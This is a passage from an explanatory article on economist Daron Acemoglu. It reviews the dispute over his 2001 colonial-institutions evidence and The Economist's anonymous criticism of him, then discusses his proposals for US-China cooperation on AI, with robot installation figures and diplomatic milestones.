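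The criticism of the evidence is serious and long predates the article. It concerns a 2001 paper in which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that Europeans built inclusive institutions in colonies where they could survive and settle, and extractive ones where disease killed them. They used historical death rates to separate the effect of institutions on a country's wealth from other causes. The economist David Albouy later objected that the paper used death rates from elsewhere for 36 of its 64 countries. He found that the results became unreliable once he corrected for this and other problems. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied in 2012 that the results held after reasonable corrections, including limits on the most extreme death rates.

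Readers can check both sides of that dispute, but they can't check an anonymous remark that Smith quotes. The magazine attributed it to a "well-known economist", after suggesting that some economists need a few drinks before they say what they think of Acemoglu. The economist accused him of using his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed". The charge would be damaging if the economist had named a policy and a place where it failed, but the remark includes neither.

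The Economist also quoted Smith by name as having "been yelling about Acemoglu for literally a decade". Smith says the line came from a tweet and that nobody at the magazine contacted him for the article. But he has at least published his reasons for criticizing Acemoglu, including his claim that Acemoglu contradicts himself about automation, so people can judge them.

Acemoglu's defenders were just as heated. A reply reprinted in the Dhaka Courier accused The Economist of "bad judgment, overweening arrogance, and bad faith", and objected in particular to the anonymous critics. In Jacobin, Garzón argued that the magazine turned on Acemoglu because he challenges the power of the technology elite, though he called Acemoglu's proposals "all too vague". Ozturk, in *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, sees the quarrel as part of a wider crisis of inequality, weak labour and concentrated technology.

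The complaint about anonymous sources is fair, but the theory about the magazine's motives is weak, since some of Acemoglu's critics were not defending Silicon Valley. The writer of the blog post had made the same criticism of the 2001 paper many times. Onoja adds that the economist Thandika Mkandawire, who died in 2020, took a similar position on Acemoglu's work as it applies to Africa. Onoja himself objects that Acemoglu's theory treats successful and failing countries separately, and so ignores what the successful ones did to the others.

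If Albouy is right about the death rates, Acemoglu's account of why some countries are rich loses some of its best-known evidence, and the theory behind his claim that AI companies are extractive is weaker. That would have little bearing on how to pay nurse practitioners, and it would not affect the argument about taxing software, which rests on American tax law and a model of how firms choose between people and machines.

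### Cooperation with China

Acemoglu thinks the United States and China should share "best practices on things that are useful for humanity". According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu's examples are disease control, productivity and global safety regulations. Acemoglu also wants the two countries to keep the AI race from getting out of control.

He is probably right that China is ahead in using AI in industry, although the clearest figures are about robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. These figures overstate the lead somewhat, because China has far more manufacturing to automate and many robots repeat fixed movements with little AI. The Chinese government is also promoting adoption, and in August 2025 it set a target of more than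 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

It is odd for Acemoglu to want to copy Chinese factories' methods, because he praises Japanese, South Korean and German carmakers for creating new tasks when they brought in robots but has offered no similar evidence about China. If Chinese factories are simply good at replacing people, sharing their methods would speed up the kind of automation he worries about. The couriers' chatbot is a better example of what Americans might learn from.

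The United States and China would find it easier to cooperate on AI safety than on productivity. Neither country gains if the other's AI helps someone make a biological weapon, whereas a more productive Chinese factory can take customers from an American one. Acemoglu also suspects that one company or country will take most of the gains from AI, and a government that believes this has little reason to help its rival become more productive. In April he told Calcalist that the world was splitting into two blocs, with China growing stronger and the United States weaker.

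Acemoglu considers cooperation between the United States and China nearly impossible for now, and says hostility to China was already bipartisan under Joe Biden. But officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was short and had no means of enforcement. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, and three days later China proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai.
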